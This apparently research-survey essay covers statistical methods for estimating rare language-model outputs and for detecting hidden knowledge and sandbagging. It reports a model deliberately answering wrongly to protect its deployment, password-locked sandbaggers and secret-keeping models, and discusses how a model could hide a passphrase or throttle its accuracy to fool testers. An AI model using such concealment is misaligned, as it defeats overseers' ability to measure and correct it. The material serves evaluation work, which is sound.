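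The forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same source as the tested ones, and that the ten highest scores already follow the pattern that still higher scores would follow. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users change their behaviour. They made forecasts for up to about a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested.

### Estimating a probability too small to observe

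When an event never appears in a sample, counting cannot distinguish a probability of one in a billion from one in a billion billion. Importance sampling avoids this problem by drawing samples from a different source that produces the event more often, then correcting the estimate for the difference between the two sources.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use it to estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to one particular prompt. They alter the model's internal activations to make it less likely to refuse, and sample from this unsafe version. They then weight every harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it:

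estimated probability = average of [P_original(answer) / P_unsafe(answer)] × (1 if harmful, 0 if not)

Suppose the original model gives a certain answer once in 100,000 samples and the unsafe version gives it once in ten. Each time the answer appears, it gets a weight of 1/10,000. About 50 of 500 samples from the unsafe version will contain it, and 50 × (1/10,000) / 500 gives the correct rate of one in 100,000. The unsafe version must be able to produce every harmful answer that the original can. If it gives some of them much less often than the original does, most runs will miss those answers and the estimate will usually be too low.

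On 313 harmful requests, estimates from 1,000 such samples mostly agreed with the results of 10,000 ordinary ones. Angell and colleagues left out requests for which ordinary sampling found nothing, so this check covers only events common enough to observe. The study cannot confirm an estimate as small as five in a trillion, which is one of those they report.

They also had another model reword each request 25 times. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. The estimate for one wording of a request is therefore a poor predictor of how a model will respond to other wordings.

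Even rare grader errors can inflate results when many answers are sampled. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests with greedy decoding, but to 74% at least once in 10,000 samples. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for about 63% of requests even if every answer were harmless. The study's grader probably made fewer errors than that, since it flagged at least one answer for only 17.9% of requests to Olmo-3-7B, but some of the 74% could still be errors.

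Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimate how often a randomly generated prompt would make a model produce a chosen next token. They use greedy decoding, so the randomness comes from the prompt and not from sampling the answer. They tested very small models of one to four layers on eight kinds of random text. To find the true probabilities, which lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000, they ran about 4.3 billion prompts of each kind. Each estimation method could use only as much computation as running about 65,000 prompts.

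Their two importance sampling methods search for prompts that produce the chosen token. One adjusts each position in the prompt separately, and the other changes one token at a time while taking the whole prompt into account. The first did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens.

The evaluator can instead use activation extrapolation, which works without finding a prompt that produces the target token. The evaluator runs ordinary prompts, records the model's activations just before it chooses a token, and estimates how often such activations would fall in the region that produces the target token. The better of two versions splits each prompt's activations into two parts and recombines parts from different prompts. With 65,000 prompts, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial combinations, enough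 to include very rare events. This version assumes that the two parts vary independently, which may not be true.

Importance sampling was more accurate in these tests, but Wu and Hilton describe a case in which it would fail. Suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its prompt, a scrambled code computed from the text. Finding a prompt that produces a particular hash is practically impossible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate because the outputs behave like random numbers.

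### Scoring the estimates and splitting the event

Comparing such methods requires deciding which errors matter most. If the true probability is one in a million, estimates of one in 100,000 and one in ten million are both wrong by a factor of ten, but the second could lead a developer to release a dangerous model. Wu and Hilton used a score that penalises underestimates more heavily. The score is undefined when the estimate is zero, which happened often, so they adjusted the estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would have outside an experiment.

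Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a score that avoids this adjustment, called the Shifted-Power Bregman loss. For a true probability q and an estimate p, it is

loss = ∫ (x − q)(x + ε)^(−α) dx, with x running from q to p

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when p is zero. The evaluator chooses α to set how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. When averaging over many events, Parulekar and Liu multiply each loss by q^(α−2), so that a tenfold error produces about the same loss for a rare event as for a more common one. With this weighting and a negligible ε, a tenfold error in either direction produces a loss of about 3.0 when α is 1.5. When α is 2, a tenfold underestimate produces a loss of 6.7 and a tenfold overestimate only 1.4.

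They also introduce an estimation method that splits a rare event into a series of likelier steps. A one-in-ten-million event is hard to sample, but it may be the last of seven steps that each have a one-in-ten chance once the previous step has happened. The method starts with a large group of activations and scores each by how close it brings the model to choosing the target token. It discards the low scorers, copies the rest, changes the copies slightly and repeats until some produce the token. Multiplying the shares that survived each step gives the estimated probability.

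On the same small models, the ranking of the methods depended on α. At α = 1.5, splitting beat Wu and Hilton's recombination method on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with it on the two-layer model. At α = 2, recombination won because it tends to overestimate, which avoids the heaviest penalties. An evaluator should therefore choose α before seeing the results.

The splitting method also relies on a fitted distribution of activations, and some of the activations it creates may not correspond to any possible text. The benchmark's smallest ground-truth probabilities are uncertain too. An event with a probability of one in a billion should occur about four times in 4.3 billion prompts, so the standard error of its estimated probability is almost half the estimate. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not as a guarantee of safety.

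In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) apply a related idea to full answers. They use the model's internal states to periodically shift the sampling budget towards partial answers that look likely to end in the rare event. All the text comes from the original model, so they do not need an unsafe version.

### Triggers outside the sample

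Suppose one model states a secret only when the prompt contains a particular ten-digit passphrase, and otherwise behaves like a second model that has never encountered the secret. If no tested prompt contains the passphrase, a forecast based only on the answers will be the same for both models, so it will be wrong for at least one of them when a prompt does contain the passphrase.

Good–Turing and KnowSum depend on rare items appearing occasionally, but here the hidden items never appear without the passphrase. Eriksson gives a similar example in which every animal lives in one cave, so an expedition finds either all of them or none. No formula can predict what is in the cave from expeditions that missed it.

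Extreme-value forecasts fail to account for prompts that contain the passphrase because they extend a line fitted to the ten highest-scoring ordinary prompts. A prompt with the passphrase may have an elicitation probability close to 100%, but it does not lie on that line.

Importance sampling for a single prompt can give a correct but misleading estimate. If altering the activations removes the need for the passphrase, the unsafe version of the model may state the secret repeatedly. The importance weights then bring the estimated probability of these answers close to zero, which is accurate for the original model with that prompt. An evaluator who looked only at this estimate would miss strong evidence that the model had stored the secret.

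Methods that use random prompts can at least include the passphrase. Wu and Hilton suggest this as a way to detect a model that behaves well only when it appears to be in training. The evaluator would choose a distribution of prompts that gives every possible input some probability, however small, and estimate the chance of a catastrophic action. But searching for a prompt that triggers the action requires some sign of getting closer. If the model compares a hash of the passphrase with a stored value, a guess with nine correct digits may look no better than a guess with none. Splitting fails for the same reason when there are no intermediate steps, and activation extrapolation fails if activations from ordinary prompts contain no trace of what the passphrase would do.

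Even a perfect estimate could give false reassurance. If the random prompts contain ten random digits where the ten-digit passphrase belongs, the probability that the model discloses the secret is about one in ten billion, even though it would almost certainly disclose it to someone who has the passphrase.

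## When the answer never appears

Suppose an evaluator draws 1,000 samples without truncation and none of them contains the ten-digit code. By the rule of three, the model gives the code in at most about 0.3% of its answers to that prompt. The samples are much weaker evidence about whether the model knows the code, because whatever keeps a known answer out of 1,000 samples may also keep it out of a million.

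Say the evaluator starts out thinking that the model is as likely as not to know the code. If the model does know it, there is a 60% chance that it would state it in at least 1% of samples, and a 40% chance that something blocks the answer almost completely. A thousand failures practically rule out the first case but leave the second untouched:

P(knows | no correct answer) = (0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 29%

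If a blocked code is no more likely to appear than a blind guess, another million failures leave the figure at 29%. To lower it further, the evaluator has to test whether something is blocking the answer. The model may be unable to recall the code under these conditions, or may be withholding it.

### Facts that a model stores but cannot recall

To separate missing facts from inaccessible ones, Calderon and colleagues sampled eight answers to every question at temperature 1. They tested whether the model had encoded a fact in two ways. In one test, the model had to continue a Wikipedia passage that stopped just before the answer. In the other, a direct question replaced the passage's unfinished last sentence. A fact counted as encoded if the model passed either test, and as known if it passed all four questions asked without the passage.

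GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts. Thinking reduced the share they could not recall from between a quarter and a third to 11–12%.

Part of the gap between encoding and recall comes from the different pass marks. A model that independently passed each of the four questions 92% of the time would fail at least one for 28% of facts. But the pass marks can't explain the whole gap. GPT-5 failed at least one of the two direct questions for 17% of the facts it had encoded, although these questions had the same answers as the encoding tests.

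Recall failures were most common for obscure facts. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth. Of the facts it encoded, it recalled 84.6% from the popular pages but 63.3% from the obscure ones. Reversing a question also made recall harder. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when asked in the original direction and 74% in reverse. With multiple-choice questions, the reverse direction was no harder for any of the 13 models, which suggests they had stored the link but could not produce the answer unaided.

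Given these results, failing to state an obscure fact is especially weak evidence that a model doesn't know it, at least for large models. Small models often lacked the fact. The 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 failed to encode 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter version. The 95–98% figure also applies only to facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages, which probably appear many times in training data, so it doesn't measure how many private codes or emails a model retains after seeing them once.

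Thinking helped mainly with facts that the models had encoded. In models trained to think before answering, the recovery rate was 40–65% for encoded facts but only 5–20% for facts they had not encoded. Their correct answers also became more consistent, which more varied guessing would not achieve. When prompted to reason step by step, most of the Gemma models, which had no such training, gave a correct answer at least once on more questions but were less consistent. We would expect this if the reasoning mostly made their guesses more varied.

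### What thinking adds to repeated sampling

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested whether reasoning brings out answers that repeated sampling would otherwise miss. They used three models that can answer with reasoning on or off: Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B. They asked each model 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a set of short factual questions, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, and sampled up to 100 answers per question in each mode.

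Every model had a higher pass@k with reasoning on, for both sets of questions, and the gap often widened as k grew. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, reasoning nearly doubled pass@k at some values of k. An evaluator who sampled only with reasoning off would have missed many answers that the same model could give with reasoning on.

The Qwen result is harder to interpret because the sampling settings changed too. Top-p was 0.8 with reasoning off and 0.95 with it on, so truncation may have made some correct answers impossible in one mode only. Gemini-2.5-Flash had the same settings in both modes. There is also no guessing baseline, and reasoning could raise pass@100 by making a model try more candidates. But accuracy on a single attempt also rose, which is harder to explain by more candidates.

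About 90% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions need only one fact, so it is not obvious why reasoning should help. Gekhman and colleagues tested two explanations on Gemini-2.5-Flash. The first is that producing more text gives the model more computation before it answers, regardless of the text's content. To test this, they replaced each reasoning trace with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. The table shows the share of questions answered correctly on a single attempt.

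| Condition | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| Repeated dummy text | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Normal reasoning | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Only traces that state facts | 30.2% | 58.4% |
| Only traces whose stated facts are all correct | 31.3% | 59.8% |

The last three rows leave out 25 of the SimpleQA-Verified questions and 39 of the EntityQuestions, so they are not exactly comparable with the first two. Still, meaningless text seems to have produced most of the improvement on a single attempt, though it did less well than real reasoning across larger numbers of attempts. Using the sentence only once helped less than repeating it, so the length of the text mattered, not just the switch to reasoning mode. On SimpleQA-Verified, lengthening the meaningless text improved performance up to about 2,000 tokens, after which performance declined.

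The second explanation is that recalling related facts makes the answer easier to retrieve. The researchers extracted the facts stated in each trace and removed any that only repeated the question or linked an answer to it. They then turned reasoning off and gave the model the remaining facts. These facts helped much more than meaningless text of the same length and recovered most of the gain in pass@k. In one case, the model could not name the tenth king of Nepal until it had a list of the first nine.

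A list could still mention the correct answer, and the model might have picked it out. When the researchers removed every fact that mentioned the answer, the benefit shrank but did not disappear. The averages are better evidence than some of the individual cases. For example, when asked what year the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, the model gave 2019 with reasoning off and the correct year, 2018, with either real reasoning or dummy text, but a one-year change could easily be luck.

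Recalled facts can also mislead the model. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of traces with only correct facts led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of traces with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Some of this difference arises because hard questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared traces for the same question. They used web searches to check the facts, so the last row of the table includes outside help and overstates what the model could do alone.

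### Six failures in mathematics

Zhou, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Hard or Just Unreached?*, argue that sampling also misses solutions to mathematics problems. They drew six samples per question from four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. They then ran each model six more times with greedy decoding, once unaltered and five times with its internal activations edited. Each edit replaced one layer's activations at the end of the prompt with, for example, zeros, random numbers or a shuffled copy. On the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH, these six runs solved 10.3–22.9% of the questions that all six samples had missed.

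Six failures are very weak evidence that a model cannot solve a question. A model that solves a question 10% of the time will fail six times in a row 53% of the time, so another six ordinary samples would also have solved some of these questions, though the 10.3–22.9% figure does not show how many.

Other results in the study suggest that the edits had little advantage over ordinary sampling. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, Mistral-Nemo-12B left 322 of 1,000 questions unsolved after six samples and 277 after nine, so each additional sample solved about 15 more. The six greedy and edited runs solved 93 of the 322, which is also about 15 per run. Across all the models and benchmarks, replacing one ordinary sample with a run that used a fixed type of edit increased the number of questions solved by only about 1.7 per 1,000.

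Some of the recovered answers also look like luck or errors in the answer key. One question asks for the difference between two hourly wages, both between about $10 and $13. The key gives $20, which is impossible, but two edited runs matched it and counted as successes.

The study gives good reason not to conclude from six failures that a question is beyond a model. It is much weaker evidence that some solutions are out of reach of ordinary sampling, because Zhou and colleagues did not test much larger numbers of samples. They also do not claim that the unaltered model would find these solutions in ordinary use.

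### Facts that a model withholds

The censored Chinese models are a ready-made test of concealment. Casademunt and colleagues asked them 90 questions on 12 sensitive topics and sampled ten answers to each at temperature 1. They compared these answers with more than 1,500 facts from the answers of GPT-4.1-mini, which is not censored on these topics. Each fact had to appear in at least three of 20 GPT-4.1-mini answers, and another model checked the facts.

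To measure what an interrogator could learn by asking repeatedly, they pooled the ten answers to each question. A fact counts as "mentioned" if more answers state it correctly than contradict it, as a "lie" if more contradict it, and as "not mentioned" if no answer does either. A fact is "mentioned" if one answer states it and none contradicts it, but a "lie" if three state it and four contradict it, even though three correct statements are better evidence of knowledge than one. The rule therefore measures what an interrogator would end up believing better than it measures what the model knows.

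By this rule, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking revealed 26% of the facts before honesty training and 73% after it. The training examples showed an assistant answering honestly despite instructions to deceive, or admitting to an earlier deception. They had nothing to do with the censored topics, so they could not have taught the model the missing facts. The trained model revealed at least nearly two thirds of the facts that the original model had not. A few of these may have been guesses. For example, candles are on the list of symbols used to remember the Tiananmen protests, but they are a natural guess for any commemoration.

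The researchers preferred questions that sometimes got truthful answers, so the study shows that honesty training can make occasional disclosures much more common, but not that it can bring out facts that would never appear otherwise. They expect that removing the internal direction associated with refusal would make it easy to get answers to questions the models always refuse, but they did not build a benchmark of such questions.

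They also chose the questions using answers from a different model, Qwen3-32B, so the smaller model may never give the answer to some of them. Ten samples are too few to tell. We also can't assume that the model was concealing the 27% of facts it did not reveal after training, because it may never have learned some of them.

Simpler methods also worked. One had the model continue a plain-text document without the special markers that normally separate a user's messages from the model's replies. Another put 16 examples of truthful answers to unrelated questions in the prompt. Both made much larger censored models, including DeepSeek-R1, more truthful. But examples of ordinary conversation and training on ordinary instructions also helped, so some of these methods may work by disrupting the censorship instead of encouraging honesty.

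The censored models could often recognise their own falsehoods. When the researchers showed a model one of its own answers as if another model had written it, it judged the answer's accuracy nearly as well as GPT-4.1-mini did. An evaluator can therefore learn something from a model's false answers even if the model never gives the true one.

### Models trained to keep a secret

Researchers can study a model that never reveals an answer by training it to hide one they chose. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 models to play a version of the party game Taboo, in which each model had to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The word never appeared in the training data, so the model had to infer it from examples of hints.

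Simple direct questions never got the Taboo models to reveal their secret words. But when a second model read the hints and made ten guesses for each Taboo model, at least one guess was correct for 95% of them. The words came from a list of 1,000 common nouns, so ten blind guesses would succeed at most about 1% of the time. The Taboo models clearly used their knowledge of the words to give hints without stating them.

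For the study's "pass@10" measure, the researchers used ten different prompts with greedy decoding, so each prompt produced only one answer. This differs from pass@k with repeated sampling, so we can't tell from the failure of direct questions whether the word would have appeared in 1,000 samples.

A later study by the same group, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, compared more methods on three kinds of secret-keeping model: new Taboo models, the models that knew the user's gender, and a model that followed coded instructions in its prompt. A smaller model acted as the auditor and tried to guess each secret. The most effective methods made the secret-keeping model continue text that someone else had started, either the beginning of its own reply, such as "My secret is:", or part of the user's next message. These methods let the auditor identify the gender and the coded instructions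 more than 90% of the time.

Methods that read the model's internal activations also helped, but less. A model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, so the activations may contain no sign of it during the refusal. Sampling at a high temperature helped only a little, mostly by producing incoherent text that happened to contain clues.

Nearly every method failed when researchers asked the Taboo models direct questions. Results improved when the researchers wrote the start of the model's reply and also asked for the word in another language, probably because training had suppressed one particular English word. The best method varied between studies. Having the model write the user's message worked well here but made the censored Qwen models less truthful, so one method's failure is only weak evidence that a model has no secret.

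### An answer with almost no probability

A more hopeful argument is that a model cannot easily hide an ability if people can check the results. If the model can do a task and testers can recognise success, they can reward its successes until it does the task reliably. This would work for many tasks, but only if the model succeeds at least once.

Being able to check an answer is not always enough to get one. Suppose a model has a secret passphrase that would make other copies of it misbehave. Testers could check any proposed phrase by giving it to another copy, but the model can give the right phrase such a low probability that it never appears in a sample. If the probability were one in a trillion, testers would need about three trillion samples for a 95% chance of seeing the phrase, which would take about 95 years at a thousand samples per second. Without a correct sample, testers have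 no correct answer to reward, and they can't train the model on the phrase directly unless they already know it.

A model needs no special skill to hide a long random string. If it knows a ten-digit code, it can refuse to answer or make up other codes. Its samples will then look the same as those from a model that has never encountered the code, because that model will practically never guess it.

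Hiding an easily guessed answer is harder. A model that guesses evenly among 200 countries will almost certainly name the right one within 1,000 samples. If the model never names Peru for one obscure Peruvian but names it at the usual rate for other obscure people, it may be avoiding the answer.

Avoiding a code crudely can also leave evidence. If the model never starts with the correct first digit, that digit will be missing from the start of hundreds of invented codes. If it avoided only the correct last digit after getting the first nine right, it would leave no visible evidence, because its guesses would almost never have the first nine right.

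Such concealment may often fail. The model would have to judge correctly that the testers do not know the answer. If they do, they can compare the answer's log-probability with those of random alternatives, or train the model on the answer directly. Many tasks, unlike recalling a passphrase, also have more than one solution. A model hiding its ability to break into a computer would have to avoid every method that works. Honesty training may also generalise to secrets that testers do not know, since the censored models became more truthful without any training examples about the censored topics. However, this training may not generalise to a passphrase that the model never states.

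### Choosing how often to be right

A model could also deliberately keep its rate of correct answers low, so that it appears to be guessing. This is harder than refusing, because the model cannot count its correct answers across conversations and has to set the right probability each time.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could roughly do this when instructed to. In one test, the models were told that they would get the same question 100 times in separate conversations, and that a given share of their answers should be A and the rest B. Both models' probabilities for A were close to the target, and GPT-4's were closer.

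GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both did worse when they had to get a chosen share of simple additions right. They normally got all of these sums right, so this tested deliberate underperformance. GPT-3.5 was much less accurate than GPT-4, and the results seemed to depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. The models may have learned to match frequencies from similar text in their training data. They were also following an instruction, which is different from choosing to deceive.

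These models are several generations old, so the results probably understate what current models can do. Even so, rough control may be enough to fake a mediocre test score but not to hide a secret. A model that tries never to state a code but does so once in 1,000 answers on average will probably reveal it within 1,000 samples.

### What to do after a null result

After a null result, the checks that take the least effort should come first, and steps that change the model or need a specially designed task can wait. The table is for cases where the evaluator knows the correct answer.

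| Step | What a positive result would add | What another null result would add |
|---|---|---|
| Check the test: turn off truncation, search the rejected samples, and ask equally obscure questions that the model should be able to answer | The first null result came from the settings or the grader | The upper limit on the success rate is sound |
| Compare the answer's log-probability with those of random alternatives | An unusually high or low rank suggests that the model has stored the answer | This prompt shows no sign of the answer, but another might |
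| Help recall: turn on reasoning, supply related facts or the original context, and reverse the question | The model probably had trouble recalling the fact | Trouble with recall becomes less likely |
| Make withholding harder: start the model's reply, use plain text, add truthful examples, or ask in another language | The model was probably withholding the fact | Only a little, since each method fails on some models |
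| Train a copy on honest answers about other subjects | Strong evidence of withholding, because the training did not supply the fact | Withholding becomes less likely, if the training made the copy more honest elsewhere |
| Look for use of the fact in other tasks, or for signs of it in the model's activations | The model has the knowledge even if it never states it | Very little if no task depends on the fact |

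Each changed condition gives the model another chance to guess correctly, so the evaluator should repeat each step on a model known to lack the fact. If that model names the right country as often as the first when both are allowed to reason, reasoning has not helped the first model recall anything. A model is very unlikely to guess a ten-digit code, but supplying the original context or the start of the reply could reveal some of the digits.

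The recall and withholding steps also overlap, because thinking can reduce withholding and examples in the prompt can aid recall. If starting the model's reply for it helps with the suspected secret but not with equally obscure facts that nobody wanted to suppress, withholding is the better explanation.

The last step covers knowledge that never appears in the output. In *Inside-Out*, for example, a probe ranked some answers first even though no sample contained them. A positive probe result still needs the controls for style and for other models' knowledge.

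The evaluator can update the earlier 29% estimate after each step. If helping recall and discouraging withholding would together reveal half of all blocked codes, and the code still does not appear, the chance that the model knows it falls from 29% to 17%. If honesty training would reveal half of the remaining blocked codes and also fails, the chance falls to 9%. The 9% figure assumes that honesty training works equally well on the codes that the other methods missed. Results from the Taboo models suggest that this is optimistic, because when one method fails to reveal a secret, other methods often fail too.

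If the evaluator does not know the code, they can compare log-probabilities only by searching through candidates, and many of the other steps can produce a code that nobody can recognise as correct. The evaluator can still check whether the same code keeps appearing under different conditions, and try it on whatever it is supposed to open.

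## What rare successes show in capability and sandbagging evaluations

Suppose a developer tests whether a model can break into computers, and it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts. That one success may matter in a capability evaluation, which measures what a user could obtain with many attempts. In a sandbagging evaluation, which tests whether the model is deliberately doing badly, the developer also has to find out why the other 999 attempts failed.

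### What a persistent user could obtain

A working exploit (a method of breaking into a system) is dangerous whether the model understood the flaw or stumbled on it. How dangerous depends largely on how easily a user can check each attempt. An exploit that appears once in 1,000 attempts costs about $1,000 on average to find if a program can test each attempt for a dollar, but takes about 1,000 hours of work if an expert has to spend an hour on each one.

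A model's lucky guess matters only if the user could not have guessed as well without it. A model that eventually names a four-digit PIN adds nothing, because anyone can try all 10,000 combinations. A capability evaluation therefore still needs a guessing baseline to show how much the model improves on blind search.

A model's score can depend heavily on how many attempts it gets. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks on the first attempt and 99.2% within four, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. If every task had been equally hard for Sol, it would have solved 96% within four attempts, so some tasks must have been much harder for it than others. Four failures on a task are compatible with a success rate as high as 53% per attempt, so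 Sol might solve more than 68.7% of the tasks with more attempts.

These figures are useful for estimating what an attacker could get from Sol, but they do not show whether Sol found the other 31% of tasks difficult or was holding back.

### Four signs of deliberate failure

An evaluator needs evidence beyond the success rate to tell whether a model finds a task difficult or is sandbagging. Each of the four signs below can also appear in an honest model.

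| Sign | Benign explanation | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Success changes with the apparent stakes | The new wording or extra text changed the answers | Keep the wording nearly the same and reverse the incentive |
| The score is below chance | The model favours one answer position, the questions are misleading, or the answer key is wrong | Shuffle the options and check the key |
| The model makes errors that a weaker model would not | Training left it with odd habits or damaged it | Look for the same errors in honest models with similar training |
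| A slight intervention produces a large gain | The model had misunderstood the task, or the intervention taught it something | Apply the same intervention to honest models |

*Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) gives a good example of how stakes can affect a model's performance. Mistral Large worked through a set of files before answering mathematics problems. One file contained a developer's note that the model would not be deployed if it did too well. The model's instructions asked for its best performance, but it solved only 66.6% of 30 problems. In one case it reasoned that "providing the correct answer might jeopardize my deployment" and decided to answer incorrectly.

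The control version had a note saying that the model would not be deployed if it did poorly, so extra text alone is not a good explanation for the low score. The model may still have read the first note as an instruction from its developer, in which case it was obeying rather than scheming. Either way, the test underestimated its ability.

*Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) mathematically models testing as a series of rounds that stops early if the agent's measured danger passes a safety threshold. It proposes a statistical test that uses the whole series of scores. Unlike an incompetent agent, a sandbagging agent has a reason to do worse as it approaches the threshold.

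Varying the stakes works only if the model treats them as real. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. A model that recognises both versions of a scenario as tests may behave the same way in each, so finding no difference is weak evidence of honesty.

### A below-chance test

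Neuropsychologists use below-chance scores to detect people who fake memory problems. On a test with two options per question, someone who remembers nothing should get about half the answers right. Someone who gets far fewer right probably recognises the correct answers and avoids them.

For n questions with m options each, the probability that blind guessing produces c or fewer correct answers is

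P(c or fewer) = Σ C(n, i) × (1/m)^i × (1 − 1/m)^(n−i), with i running from 0 to c

Suppose a model answers 100 four-option questions and gets 12 right. Guessing would get 25 right on average, and 12 or fewer only about 0.1% of the time. If the options were in random order and the answer key is correct, the model probably used some knowledge of the right answers to avoid them.

The test is much weaker when the model knows only a few of the answers. If each question has m options, and the model knows a share q of the answers, deliberately gets those questions wrong and guesses the rest, its expected score is (1 − q)/m. With four options and q at 60%, that is 10%, which is easy to detect with 100 questions. If q is only 20%, the expected score rises to 20%, and a model that guessed on every question would get 20 or fewer out of 100 right about 15% of the time. The evaluator would then need about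 440 questions for an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level.

A model can also avoid detection by choosing at random on questions it could answer. It would then score at chance, so a chance-level score does not rule out sandbagging.

In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) tried the test on three small models from the Qwen, Llama and Phi families. Cacioli told each model to "deliberately underperform" and gave it 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects. Guessing would produce 50 correct answers per subject on average. To allow for 12 tests, Cacioli required a p-value below about 0.083%, which means 29 or fewer correct answers. The lowest score in any subject was 78 correct answers (15.6%), well above that threshold.

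This is partly because Qwen and Phi mostly ignored the instruction. The prompt also told the models to perform like "a much weaker model", which would normally score at or above chance. The below-chance test would therefore not flag a model that followed this instruction perfectly.

When Cacioli told the models to choose the option least likely to be correct, Qwen and Phi scored below 10% in seven of eight cases. Qwen got about four of 167 economics questions right. Random guessing would produce a score that low about once in 7,000 tests. These models could recognise and avoid correct answers, but did not do so when told only to underperform.

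Llama did follow the original instruction, but by favouring the options labelled E and F. A follow-up study, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026), rotated the options to test whether Llama was choosing by position or by content. Llama chose E 51.2% of the time before the rotation and 49.9% afterwards. With the options rotated, it was right 72.1% of the time when the correct answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A, compared with an honest score of 38.0%.

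Llama's preference for later positions explains why the 4.3% is far below the 10% expected from guessing. If the correct option were often A, an ignorant model with the same preference could therefore look like a sandbagger. Shuffling the options removes this problem, because a model that always picks E will then be right about 10% of the time.

Cacioli suggests treating a sudden preference for a few positions as a sign of sandbagging in itself. The evidence comes from one model that complied with one explicit instruction, and the false-positive rate is unknown. Other stressful or unusual prompts might produce the same preference.

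Open-ended questions allow a similar test only when guessing would often succeed, as with the nationality but not the ten-digit code.

### Five models, two sandbaggers

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes the results of an exercise led by the UK AI Security Institute, in which one team trained models to sandbag and another tried to detect them. The sandbaggers were "password-locked", which means they were trained to perform badly on some tasks unless the prompt contained a password or trigger. The researchers could confirm that a model still had the ability by supplying the password.

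The auditors received five models and a small honest model for comparison. They did not know how many of the five were sandbagging. In the first phase, they had 160 person-hours to read answers, change prompts and probe the models' internal states. In the second, they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models on up to 16 correct demonstrations per evaluation. To win, they had to give every sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and every honest model no more than 50%, with clear supporting evidence.

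| Model | What the auditors did not know | Probability of sandbagging, phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Honest, with a habit of using double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Honest, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest copy of a small model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

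The auditors classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Flipping a coin for each model would have classified 2.5 correctly on average. In the first phase, the auditors flagged all three honest models and concluded that only Cedar was fit for release. They probably exaggerated their probabilities because of the scoring rules, but this doesn't explain why they suspected the wrong models.

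Even their one success in the first phase was partly luck. Oak was sandbagging on the hacking challenges, and they gave this a 75% probability. But they gave a 92% probability that it was sandbagging on a set of reasoning tasks, and it was not.

Imitation of a weaker model was enough to defeat the auditors' black-box tests, which used only the models' inputs and outputs.

Strange errors were a poor guide to sandbagging because the honest models made them too. Baobab was making real mistakes, but an AI system that the auditors used to review answers reported "strong evidence of sandbagging". It cited the calculation "33.9 - 105.7 = 33.9", some gibberish in chemistry answers, and a score of 49.9%, which it described as suspiciously close to half. Yew had the same ability as the small model the auditors compared it with, but it looked suspicious because they expected a larger model to do better.

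Changing the prompt also produced misleading gains. The auditors tried 16 system prompts, some with no obvious connection to the tasks, such as Bible verses. Many helped honest models at least as much as they helped sandbaggers. The best method in the first phase was probably a probe for deception, which gave high readings for Cedar on many tasks. It also reacted to the double negatives in Baobab and Oak, and the auditors did not trust it enough to rely on it.

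### What one demonstration changed

In the second phase, the auditors trained copies of a model on a single correct solution to an evaluation task. This revealed Cedar's hidden ability, with large gains across several kinds of task. The auditors ran out of time to try this on Oak, but Taylor and colleagues found after the game that it raised Oak's score on the hacking challenges by about 35 percentage points.

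Honest models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and the small comparison model gained 10 on a set of reasoning tasks. Most models became almost perfect at tic-tac-toe, because their opponent always responded the same way, so they could win by copying the moves in the demonstration.

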